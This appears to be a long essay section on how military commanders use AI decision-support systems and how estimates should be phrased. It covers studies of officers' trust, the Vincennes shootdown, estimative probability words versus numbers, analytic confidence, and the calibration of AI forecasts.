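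In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The cadets controlled a remote gun and had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to whether the cadets shot correctly, though an experiment with 81 people could easily miss a small effect. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to disregard the software, which is plausible when the question is whether a man is holding a rifle or a camera.

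### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed people much closer to a commander's position. They were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55, and the services choose their generals and admirals from this group. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of a scenario to measure how much each one matters. Every officer read about nine versions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in each. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

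Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It was 0.68 when humans shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was about 0.09 higher with international regulation than without it. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when they were highest. Lushenko concludes that officers weigh several considerations and do not defer to machines uncritically.

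These answers are weaker evidence about advice than the paper's focus on strategic decision-making suggests, because the scenarios described technologies for tasks such as strikes, relaying communications and collecting intelligence, and none asked an officer to weigh a recommendation. An officer who gives a low score to a system that kills many civilians may be condemning its use without doubting its accuracy. Stated trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. The Olympic forecasters called the advice unhelpful, but it still changed their estimates. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is close to a definition of algorithm aversion. That officer might still be swayed by a polished estimate during a crisis, and Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of one.

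### Correct data aboard the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the disaster as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) does not support this account. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its makers had never advertised that it could. It correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew told their captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

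The mistake began when an operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from another plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner that had just taken off from the same airfield. Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian signal, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains, but the officer coordinating air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft sent both kinds. A sailor checked the published flight schedule and wrongly reported that there was no such flight. By then the crew believed they were tracking an Iranian F-14 fighter.

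20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the console directly in front of him. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and relied on what his officers told him. The large display he was watching could not show altitude.

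A medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people reject data that don't fit the situation they expect. *The Vicennes incident* explores a more mundane possibility, that the crew confused two computer-assigned track numbers and read another aircraft's altitude. Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the captain had little time and many other reasons to suspect an attack.

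Algorithm aversion poorly describes what happened on the Vincennes, because nobody aboard seems to have compared the system's altitude with their own judgment and preferred their judgment. The consoles showed correct data, but it never reached the captain, who had to decide. A commander today faces the same danger whenever a staff officer summarises an AI system's output aloud or on a slide, and well-calibrated trust in the system would not help. Crowe recommended examining a way to show on the large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that the captain could see it without relying on anyone's report.

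### From cadets to commanders

The West Point cadets were about 22 years old and had never commanded a unit in war. They worked alone, had seconds to answer and received advice without reasons. Senior officers deciding whether to reinforce a border have experience that might help them spot a bad estimate, but no picture to check it against. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with mid-career and senior officers, and using teams to study what happens when trusting the system is standing procedure.

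Recent wargames come closer to real staff work, but most have not measured whether officers follow AI too readily or too little. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which officers used language models to wargame courses of action, and it emphasises gains in speed, depth and rigour. Another article in the journal reports that AI increased planners' output and helped novices apply doctrine during a November 2025 exercise at the college. Neither article shows whether officers reject a bad course of action when the software proposes one.

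The US Air Force has compared human planners with software in an exercise called DASH-3. The humans took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team responsible, said the comparison with the software had many caveats. He also said the team had observed no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes generate. The exercise therefore provided no evidence on whether the officers would have caught one.

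## Should likelihood and confidence be given in words or in numbers?

The most important sentences in strategic advice usually contain a word such as "likely" or "possible". Intelligence agencies have standard words for probabilities, known as estimative language. Analysts have argued for more than 70 years about whether readers understand these words, and the same doubt applies to any AI decision-support system that uses them.

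### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year was "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate at the CIA, recalls that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, who, like his staff, had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

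The phrase had let the board agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it meant, and nobody would have noticed if a reader hadn't asked. A commander who receives such a sentence can't tell whether the staff agrees on the odds or only on the wording.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of the words. They first matched 11 phrases to 11 levels of probability, but decided that the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt had five levels:

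- almost certain: 93 percent, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75 percent, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50 percent, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30 percent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 percent, give or take about 5.

They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious" before it. Kent also warned readers not to take "unlikely" as a dismissal. If analysts wrote that Fidel Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they meant there was about a one in four chance that he would.

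Some colleagues laughed at the chart, and others objected that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent called these opponents "poets" and sided with the "mathematicians", but he admitted that the poets had one strong argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss a word's precise meaning however carefully an analyst chooses it.

The problem is worse for some words than for others. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside the essay, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials what odds they attached to common phrases. The analysts' most frequent answer for "probably" was 75 percent, and 90 percent of them were within ten points of it. For "serious possibility", only 49 percent were that close to the most frequent answer. Policy officials also gave several of the stronger terms lower odds than analysts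 did. "Highly likely", for example, most often meant 90 percent to analysts and 80 percent to policy officials. A staff that sticks to "probably" and "unlikely" therefore avoids only some of the confusion.

### The American and British scales

US agencies now have an official scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI, which oversees the agencies, approved the standards again in June 2023. British analysts use a "probability yardstick" that the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

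| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | About 55–75% |
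| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The scales can give a combined headquarters different impressions of the same estimate, even though they look similar. A 42 percent chance of attack is "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one. NATO has its own five-term scale, on which "likely" covers 60 to 90 percent, so an 85 percent chance is "likely" in a NATO report but "very likely" in an American one. The British scale has gaps between its bands and no term for exactly 50 percent. The American bands share their edges, so 20 percent can be "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

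Even a reader who knows the scale by heart loses information when a band is wide. In an invented example, a commander could reinforce a border at a cost of 3 units, counting money, fatigue and the risk of provoking the other side. If an attack comes, the reinforcements will prevent a loss of 5 units. Reinforcing is worthwhile on average if

probability of attack × 5 > 3

or, in other words, if the probability is above 60 percent. "Likely" covers everything from 55 to 80 percent in the American scale, so a commander who reads that an attack is likely doesn't know whether reinforcing is worthwhile. The analyst who wrote the word may well have known.

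The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former US analyst, proposes replacing the seven bands with four broader ones. Its author has written and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. The piece also argues that analysts can't judge human behaviour to within five percentage points, but the directive requires that precision only near 0 and 100 percent. Its other bands are 10 to 25 points wide. Broader bands would be easier to apply, but they would leave more commanders in the same position as the one deciding whether to reinforce the border.

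### What readers make of the official words

Publishing a scale helps only if readers look at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from real US intelligence reports. One predicted that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the report's writers meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the table in Directive 203, and a third could see the numerical range by moving the mouse over the term. A fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

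The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one:

overlap = width of the shared part ÷ width from the lowest to the highest value in either range

For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19. The overlap is therefore 10 ÷ 19, or 53 percent. Average overlap was 32 percent with words alone, 39 percent with the link, 40 percent with the mouse-over and 66 percent with the brackets.

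This measure penalizes readers who give narrow ranges. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 70 percent scores only 40 percent, although the whole range lies inside the official band. A simpler measure is whether a reader's best estimate fell inside the band. Best estimates did so 59 percent of the time with words alone and 82 percent of the time with numbers added in brackets, so by this measure the numbers cut misreadings by more than half.

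Fewer than half of the people with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for only about two of the eight sentences. A key at the back of a briefing or behind a button on a screen is therefore a poor substitute for a number in the sentence.

Researchers have since tested whether words add anything to numbers. They showed 1,202 Canadians and Americans NATO's scale, then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians in which it was either likely or unlikely that half would survive, or that half would die. Some participants saw the likelihood in words, some as the corresponding range of numbers, and some as both. Those who saw only words hardly distinguished between the terms, and their median estimate was about 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely". Numbers alone worked as well as numbers with words, and both worked much better than words alone.

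This result probably exaggerates how badly people read the words. The forecast was about *half* of the civilians, which may have made some participants think of 50 percent, and those who saw a range could copy it. Both experiments show that people understand the analyst's meaning better with numbers, but neither shows that they make better decisions. A headquarters whose rules require the official terms can still add numbers beside them without making the advice harder to read.

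Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that printed scores out of ten beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts resisted at first because they worried that readers might think the figures were scientifically calculated. According to the official who ran the trial, the analysts got used to the numbers, which also drew more attention to the unit's estimates.

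### The recommendation hidden in a word

A word such as "unlikely" can also convey a recommendation. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments in which 258 and then 601 Canadians and Americans imagined a financial adviser's forecast about a share price. In the second experiment, the adviser described the chance of a substantial rise either in words ("unlikely" or "likely") or in corresponding numbers ("about a 25% chance" or "about a 75% chance"). The adviser never recommended buying or not buying. Participants rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation.

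"Unlikely" conveyed the adviser's recommendation more clearly than it conveyed the probability, while "25%" conveyed the probability more clearly. Participants took "unlikely" to mean 48 percent on average but disagreed very widely, so many had little idea of the odds but still felt they knew what the adviser wanted them to do. At the higher probability, "likely" and "75%" conveyed the recommendation about equally clearly.

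According to Collins and Mandel, the difference arises because "unlikely" makes people think about the event not happening, while "a 25% chance" makes them think about it happening. An officer told that a bridge is unlikely to be mined may drive across it, but one told that there is a 25% chance of mines may send for engineers. Kent noticed the same thing in 1964 and wrote in a footnote that "improbable" sounds too negative for an important event with a 30% chance.

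A recommendation hidden in a statement of likelihood can weaken a commander's independence because it is hard to question. The commander can ask why if a staff writes "do not reinforce", but may absorb the same advice as a mere description of the enemy if the staff writes "an attack is unlikely".

Numbers don't remove this problem entirely, since "a 25 percent chance of mines" and "a 75 percent chance of a safe crossing" also emphasise different outcomes. Stating both the chance that the bridge is mined and the chance that it isn't seems an easy precaution, though Collins and Mandel did not test it. They recommend separating forecasts from advice, with numbers for the forecasts and reasoned arguments for the advice.

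The experiments also suggest that people judge forecasters partly by luck. After a low forecast, participants found the adviser who had said "unlikely" less credible than the one who had given a number if the price rose, and more credible if it fell. Credibility depended most on whether the hidden recommendation had turned out well. Once the researchers accounted for that, the accuracy of the stated probability made almost no difference, even when the adviser used numbers. A commander's general impression of a system's past forecasts is therefore a poor guide to how good they were. Somebody has to keep a record of the probabilities and the outcomes, which is much easier if the forecasts contain numbers.

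### Do numbers create an illusion of rigour?

The main objection to numbers is that they make judgments look more scientific than they are. PHIA gives this as its reason for using words, since most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages". If the objection is right, a commander who reads "65 percent" will trust a guess as if it were a measurement and act on it too quickly.

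Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security professionals at two military colleges. Most were US officers around the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilian officials. They read about a possible operation, with the odds in either words or numbers, and rated their support for the operation and for waiting for more information, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

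One operation was a raid to rescue three American hostages in Syria. In the middle version of the scenario, it was "likely", or there was a 65 percent chance, that the hostages were at the suspected compound. If they were, the raid was "very likely" (80 percent) to bring them out alive. There was an "even chance" (50 percent) of American casualties, and the raid was "unlikely" (35 percent) to harm civilians.

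Among the 199 professionals at one college, who read only this version, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. At the other college, 208 professionals read about the raid, a drone strike and aid to local forces, with better or worse odds. Numbers lowered support for the middle version of the raid by 0.92, but the drop across all the scenarios was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. In a much larger sample of online workers, numbers lowered support for all three kinds of operation.

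These results contradict the objection, which predicts more support for action and less interest in further information. But they don't show that numbers make people more careful, because the numbers may have changed what readers thought the odds were. Friedman and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean 16 percent, "likely" 69 percent and "very likely" 85 percent. For someone who read the words that way, the chance of finding the hostages and bringing them out alive was 59 percent (0.69 × 0.85), and the chance of harming civilians was 16 percent. Those who saw numbers were given a 52 percent chance of success (0.65 × 0.80) and a 35 percent chance of harming civilians. It is reasonable to support a raid with those odds less, whether they are given in words or in numbers.

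The officers who saw words also saw them on an evenly spaced scale, which may have brought their interpretations closer to the numbers. But even if misreading the words explains the whole effect, the result supports using numbers. If an analyst means 35 percent and the commander thinks they mean 16 percent, the commander will approve raids that he or she would reject with a correct understanding of the estimate.

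The experiment may also have understated the risk of using numbers. Both versions of the hostage scenario stated that the analysts' judgments were subjective and their information incomplete, and that warning could have prevented an illusion of rigour. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a machine displays "65%" without such a warning.

Numbers did cause trouble when the professionals had to make estimates of their own. In a second experiment, the 208 participants at one of the colleges answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven words. Friedman and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score:

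Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a lower score is better. The score penalizes overconfidence, because saying 95 percent instead of 80 improves it by less than 0.04 if the statement is true but worsens it by about 0.26 if the statement is false.

The people who used percentages scored 14 percent worse on average. Their estimates were more extreme, averaging 26 points from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for those who used words. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the gap in scores, and among the better half the two groups did not differ significantly. The gap was smaller, at 6 to 11 percent, under several other ways of converting the words into numbers. Friedman and colleagues suspect that professional analysts would do better, since another project found that an hour's training reduced overconfidence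 and a study of real intelligence estimates found that analysts were underconfident on the whole. Scholars still disagree about whether officials tend to be overconfident or underconfident, as Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

Together, the two experiments support giving commanders numbers and training the people who produce them. A commander who writes down an estimate before seeing the system's answer may need the same training, because he or she is also producing a number.

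None of these experiments measured anchoring, the main worry with AI advice. The Olympic forecasters did shift their estimates toward the percentages they saw, but that study did not include words. "Likely" might anchor readers less than "70 percent" because it gives them no exact value to start from. But readers can also interpret a vague word to fit what they already believe. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which people's beliefs about climate change influenced how they read the probability words in climate reports, although their own study found no such link with political orientation for the intelligence sentences. A commander who already expects an attack might read "likely" as 80 percent and take it as confirmation, when the analyst meant 55. A number would at least make the disagreement visible.

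### Why "likely, with low confidence" makes sense

A reader can't tell from a probability how good the evidence behind it is. Suppose someone has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads. A second coin is visibly bent, but nobody has tossed it or can tell which side the bend favours. The best estimate for heads is 50 percent for both coins, but ten more tosses would hardly change the estimate for the first, while ten tosses of the second might change its estimate a great deal.

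Analytic confidence describes how sound the basis for an estimate is, separate from how probable the event is. "An attack is likely, and we have low confidence in this judgment" means that the best estimate is around 70 percent and the evidence for it is thin. The two statements are compatible, just as someone can reasonably give even odds on a bent coin while knowing little about it.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low under three headings. The information base covers the sources. Analytical rigour covers how the analysts examined them, on the assumption that better methods produce better estimates. Complexity and volatility covers the subject itself, such as how quickly a crisis is changing. PHIA also asks analysts to state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what could reduce it. That statement is probably more useful than the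 rating, because a commander can act on "our only source is a single informant" but not on "moderate".

Some combinations of likelihood and confidence make little sense. A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, gives two invented examples. An analyst could plausibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it would be nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will.

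A well-made estimate already takes into account what new information is likely to show, so on average the later estimate should equal the present one. An estimate of 97 percent can therefore fall to 50 percent at most 6 percent of the time. Even if it rose to 100 percent the rest of the time, the average would be 0.06 × 50 + 0.94 × 100, or 97. Analysts who think there is a serious chance that tomorrow's report will overturn their conclusion should not put it at 97 percent today. An estimate near 50 percent has much more room to move in both directions.

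### How the agencies blurred the two ideas

The university's paper describes a long-running confusion about what "confidence" means. In the 1950s, the word mostly referred to margins of error around numbers such as Soviet production figures. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for confidence in the sources. This separated the two ideas clearly, but the agency dropped the experiment. By the early 2000s, national estimates often included confidence levels without defining them, as did the October 2002 estimate that wrongly judged Iraq to have weapons of mass destruction.

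Congress responded in 2004 by requiring intelligence products to express "uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the term. All the agencies emphasised source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that the adversary was deceiving them. Senior readers complained that they couldn't tell what the ratings meant, especially when a sentence contained both a probability and a confidence level.

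In 2013 a senior official, Robert Cardillo, told analysts to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements, and the 2015 version of the directive bans them from the same sentence. This rules out phrases such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", which a hurried reader could take to be about the odds of an attack or the quality of the sources. But separate sentences don't help if writers are unsure what belongs in each. Cardillo's guidance described confidence as the "degree of conviction" in a judgment, which sounds much like a probability. According to the university's paper, confusion continued at least until December 2018, and most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

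The same confusion arose in discussions before the 2011 US raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. Analysts gave President Barack Obama conflicting probabilities that bin Laden was there. Estimates can conflict because analysts have different evidence, interpret the same evidence differently, or are more or less reluctant to commit themselves. Conflicting estimates don't by themselves mean that the chances are even.

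Suppose three teams study the same photographs and estimate the likelihood at 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average is 70 percent, and the spread shows that competent people disagree about what the photographs mean. A commander who responds to the disagreement by falling back to 50 percent discards most of what the teams found. The commander should instead ask whether the team at 90 percent saw something the team at 50 percent missed.

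### How far could the estimate move?

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, propose splitting confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the estimate's responsiveness to new information. The bin Laden discussion mixed at least the range of opinion with the probability itself. Responsiveness is the least familiar of the three and perhaps the most useful to a commander, because it affects whether to decide now or wait.

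Suppose a commander should reinforce the border if the probability of attack is above 60 percent. The staff estimates 70 percent, so the commander should reinforce. But a reconnaissance flight tomorrow will look for bridging equipment near the river. The staff thinks the flight has a 60 percent chance of finding it, which would raise the probability of attack to 90 percent. If the flight finds nothing, the probability will fall to 40 percent. These figures are consistent, since 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70.

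Reinforcing now is worth 0.7 × 5 − 3, or 0.5 units, more on average than doing nothing. If the commander waits, there is a 60 percent chance of learning that reinforcement is worth 0.9 × 5 − 3, or 1.5 units, and a 40 percent chance of learning that it isn't worthwhile. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9 units, on average. The commander should wait for the flight unless the delay reduces the value of waiting by more than 0.4 units, for example because the reinforcements might arrive too late.

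Now suppose the estimate is still 70 percent, but the staff expects nothing in the coming week to move it by more than five points. Every probability from 65 to 75 percent is above the threshold, so waiting can't change the decision and the commander should reinforce at once. The phrase "likely, with moderate confidence" could describe both situations.

Friedman and Zeckhauser found in an experiment that each part of confidence separately affected how national security professionals evaluated risky decisions. In a second experiment, even inexperienced forecasters could tell the parts apart. The experiments suggest that people can understand and use these distinctions, but don't show that doing so improves their decisions.

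Existing rules include some of this proposal. Under Directive 203, analysts should identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change their judgments, and PHIA's common standards also cover opportunities to collect the missing information. But a list of indicators doesn't show a commander how much each one would change the judgment. "Finding bridging equipment would raise our estimate from 70 to 90 percent" is more useful than "We are watching for bridging equipment".

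How far evidence can move an estimate also depends on the question. Bin Laden either was or wasn't in the compound, so better evidence could in principle have brought the probability close to 0 or 100 percent. But if an adversary hasn't decided whether to attack, even perfect intelligence about its thinking might leave the estimate near 60 percent. A commander who waits for certainty in that case won't have it before the attack.

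### Rewriting a vague sentence

A staff or an AI system might write:

"There is a serious possibility of enemy offensive action in the north in the near future."

The commander can't tell how probable this is, what would count as offensive action, when it might happen or why anyone believes it. A better version, using the figures above, would be:

"There is a 70 percent chance (likely) that at least one enemy brigade will cross the river within seven days, and a 30 percent chance that none will. This estimate is based on satellite images of fuel convoys and one intercepted order cancelling leave. No source has yet reported bridging equipment. If tomorrow's reconnaissance flight finds it, the estimate will rise to about 90 percent. If not, it will fall to about 40 percent."

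The new version defines an event and a deadline, so in a week the staff can record whether the event happened. It includes the official term alongside the number for readers who expect it, and it states the chance of no crossing, which makes it less like a disguised recommendation. The commander can also challenge each part separately, for instance by pointing out that the enemy cancels leave every year at this time.

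Stating the basis might have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, because someone would have had to write that the central claim rested on a chatbot's answer. An analyst who no longer knew where the claim came from would have found that sentence hard to write, and the difficulty would have been a warning.

The rewritten advice is more than four times as long as the original, and a briefing written entirely this way would be unreadable. Kent advised identifying the few estimates that matter and making sure the reader knows which they are. For the commander at the border, those are the estimates that could fall on either side of 60 percent.

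## Can an AI system's own statements of uncertainty be trusted?

A commander can ask an analyst how they arrived at a 70 percent chance of an attack. If software displays the same figure, where it came from depends on the kind of software. At least three different calculations can appear on a screen as "confidence", and none of them measures analytic confidence as intelligence agencies use the term.

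### Three numbers under one label

War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an opinion piece by a military pilot and a data engineer, imagines a soldier whose drone finds three men a kilometre away. Judging by where they are, what they are doing and how they look, the software puts the chance that they are hostile at 59 percent. A figure like this usually comes from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories after training on labelled examples. For each new image, the classifier computes a total for every category and converts the totals into scores, typically with this formula:

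score for a category = e^(its total) ÷ sum of e^(total) over all categories

An image classifier can convert totals of 2, 1 and 0.1 for "tank", "lorry" and "bus" into scores of 66, 24 and 10 percent. The scores always add up to 100 percent, even if the camera is pointing at an inflatable decoy and the classifier has no category for decoys. A high score for "tank" means that the image resembles the tanks in the training data more than the lorries or buses. It can't be trusted as the probability of a tank unless such scores have been checked against real objects in similar conditions.

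A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every candidate and picking one. If someone asks it for the odds of an attack, it produces "70 percent" in the same way as the rest of the sentence. The number may follow from careful reasoning earlier in the answer, or it may just resemble the numbers people write in such sentences. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found calibration errors of up to 44 percent when five commercial models expressed uncertainty in their answers. Training a model on the outcomes of real events gave better-calibrated forecasts than prompting or repeated sampling alone, according to *Future-as-Label* (2026).

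Software can also put the same question to a model 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and report how many answers agree. If 18 of them predict an attack, the screen may show 90 percent. Disagreement among the answers is a warning that the question is hard or badly worded, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because every run uses the same training and usually the same documents. Asking other models as well doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts and found that all three tended to overestimate how likely events were, so averaging them would not have removed the error.

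All these calculations take the input as given. If a forged ship's manifest misstates the cargo, a classifier can still score the document as genuine, a model can write "95 percent", and 20 runs can agree on the wrong answer.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

To find out whether a system's percentages mean what they appear to mean, testers collect many forecasts, wait for the outcomes and group the forecasts by stated probability. Suppose a system has made 50 forecasts about movements of troops and ships:

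| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The system is nearly right at the low end and badly overconfident at the high end. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, with each gap weighted by the share of forecasts it covers. Here it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.10.

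The Brier score also reflects how well the system separates events that happen from those that don't. Each of the 14 events that followed a 90 percent forecast adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the six failures adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The average over all 50 forecasts is 0.226. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, so the system does only slightly better than that. If the testers relabelled its 90 percent forecasts as 70 percent and the pattern continued, the score would improve to 0.21. This correction, called recalibration, makes the stated probabilities more accurate but doesn't improve the system's ability to tell which events will happen.

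A low Brier score can be misleading on its own. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that the score doesn't establish how much information a model extracts from an individual question, so testers compare it with the base rate, the frequency of such events in general. If an adversary attacks in two weeks out of every hundred, a program that gives a zero percent chance every week will get an excellent score of 0.02 without ever warning of an attack.

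### Too few wars to learn from

Strategic warning concerns rare events, so testers have few outcomes to check a system's estimates against. Suppose a system puts the chance of attack at 5 percent in each of 20 crises, and the true chance is 15 percent. A commander who relied on the system could leave a border undefended. Yet there is about an 18 percent chance that the 20 crises would produce at most one attack, which is what testers would expect if the 5 percent estimate were correct. Twenty comparable crises could also take decades to accumulate, and by then the armed forces would have replaced the software many times.

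The outcomes can be ambiguous too. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave five models news from 11 moments in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran and asked 42 questions, such as whether the United Kingdom was likely to become directly involved. Each question needed a cutoff date, and they acknowledge that an earlier or later one could have changed some of the answers. People could also disagree about what counts as "direct involvement". The 42 questions are not independent tests either, because they all concern one war and a single ceasefire could have settled many of them at once.

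Testers can get more data by asking about smaller events, such as whether a port will reopen or a brigade will leave its barracks. This lets them catch a badly overconfident system quickly. But good calibration on such events is only weak evidence of good calibration on whether a government will go to war.

### How good are current models at geopolitical forecasts?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench is the institute's own benchmark and covers many subjects besides geopolitics. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the AI systems had kept improving while the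 human baseline stayed fixed. The institute had already listed this caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the forecasters on the benchmark did worse on these questions than the market price they had been given, and none clearly beat it. Most forecasters would have done better by copying the price. A headquarters usually has no such price for its own questions, and certainly not for secret ones.

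Models with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models that could search for evidence. Its 287 questions, asked as of 1 July 2026, ranged from company earnings to the weather, and the test screened out information from later dates. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was the most accurate, with a Brier score of about 0.17. Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, was almost as accurate but had nearly twice the calibration error (0.110 against 0.058). A commander could therefore rely more on GPT-6 Astra's stated percentages than on Claude Opus 5.5's, at least on questions like these.

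Small samples produce some calibration error by chance. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.06 on 287 questions spread evenly over ten groups, so GPT-6 Astra's figure may be mostly due to chance. Only 15 of the questions were about geopolitics, and for a set that small the same calculation gives an error of about 0.27, far more than any difference between the leading models.

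Access to news and web pages improved every model's overall accuracy, but it helped least on geopolitical questions, where the average gain was small and some models became less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that coverage before an event consists largely of commentary and competing predictions. They also traced errors to models giving a specific but unofficial report more weight than a newer official statement. Intelligence staffs are tempted to do the same, because a specific rumour is more exciting than an official denial.

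The Iran study scored the models' forecasts as one minus the average gap between forecast and outcome. They averaged 0.79 on economic effects and 0.67 each on escalation and political signalling, which fits the idea that oil markets are easier to predict than leaders. But this score doesn't measure calibration, and it rewards overstating confidence. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect 0.58 for stating 70 percent and 0.70 for claiming to be certain. The Brier score removes that incentive. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe.

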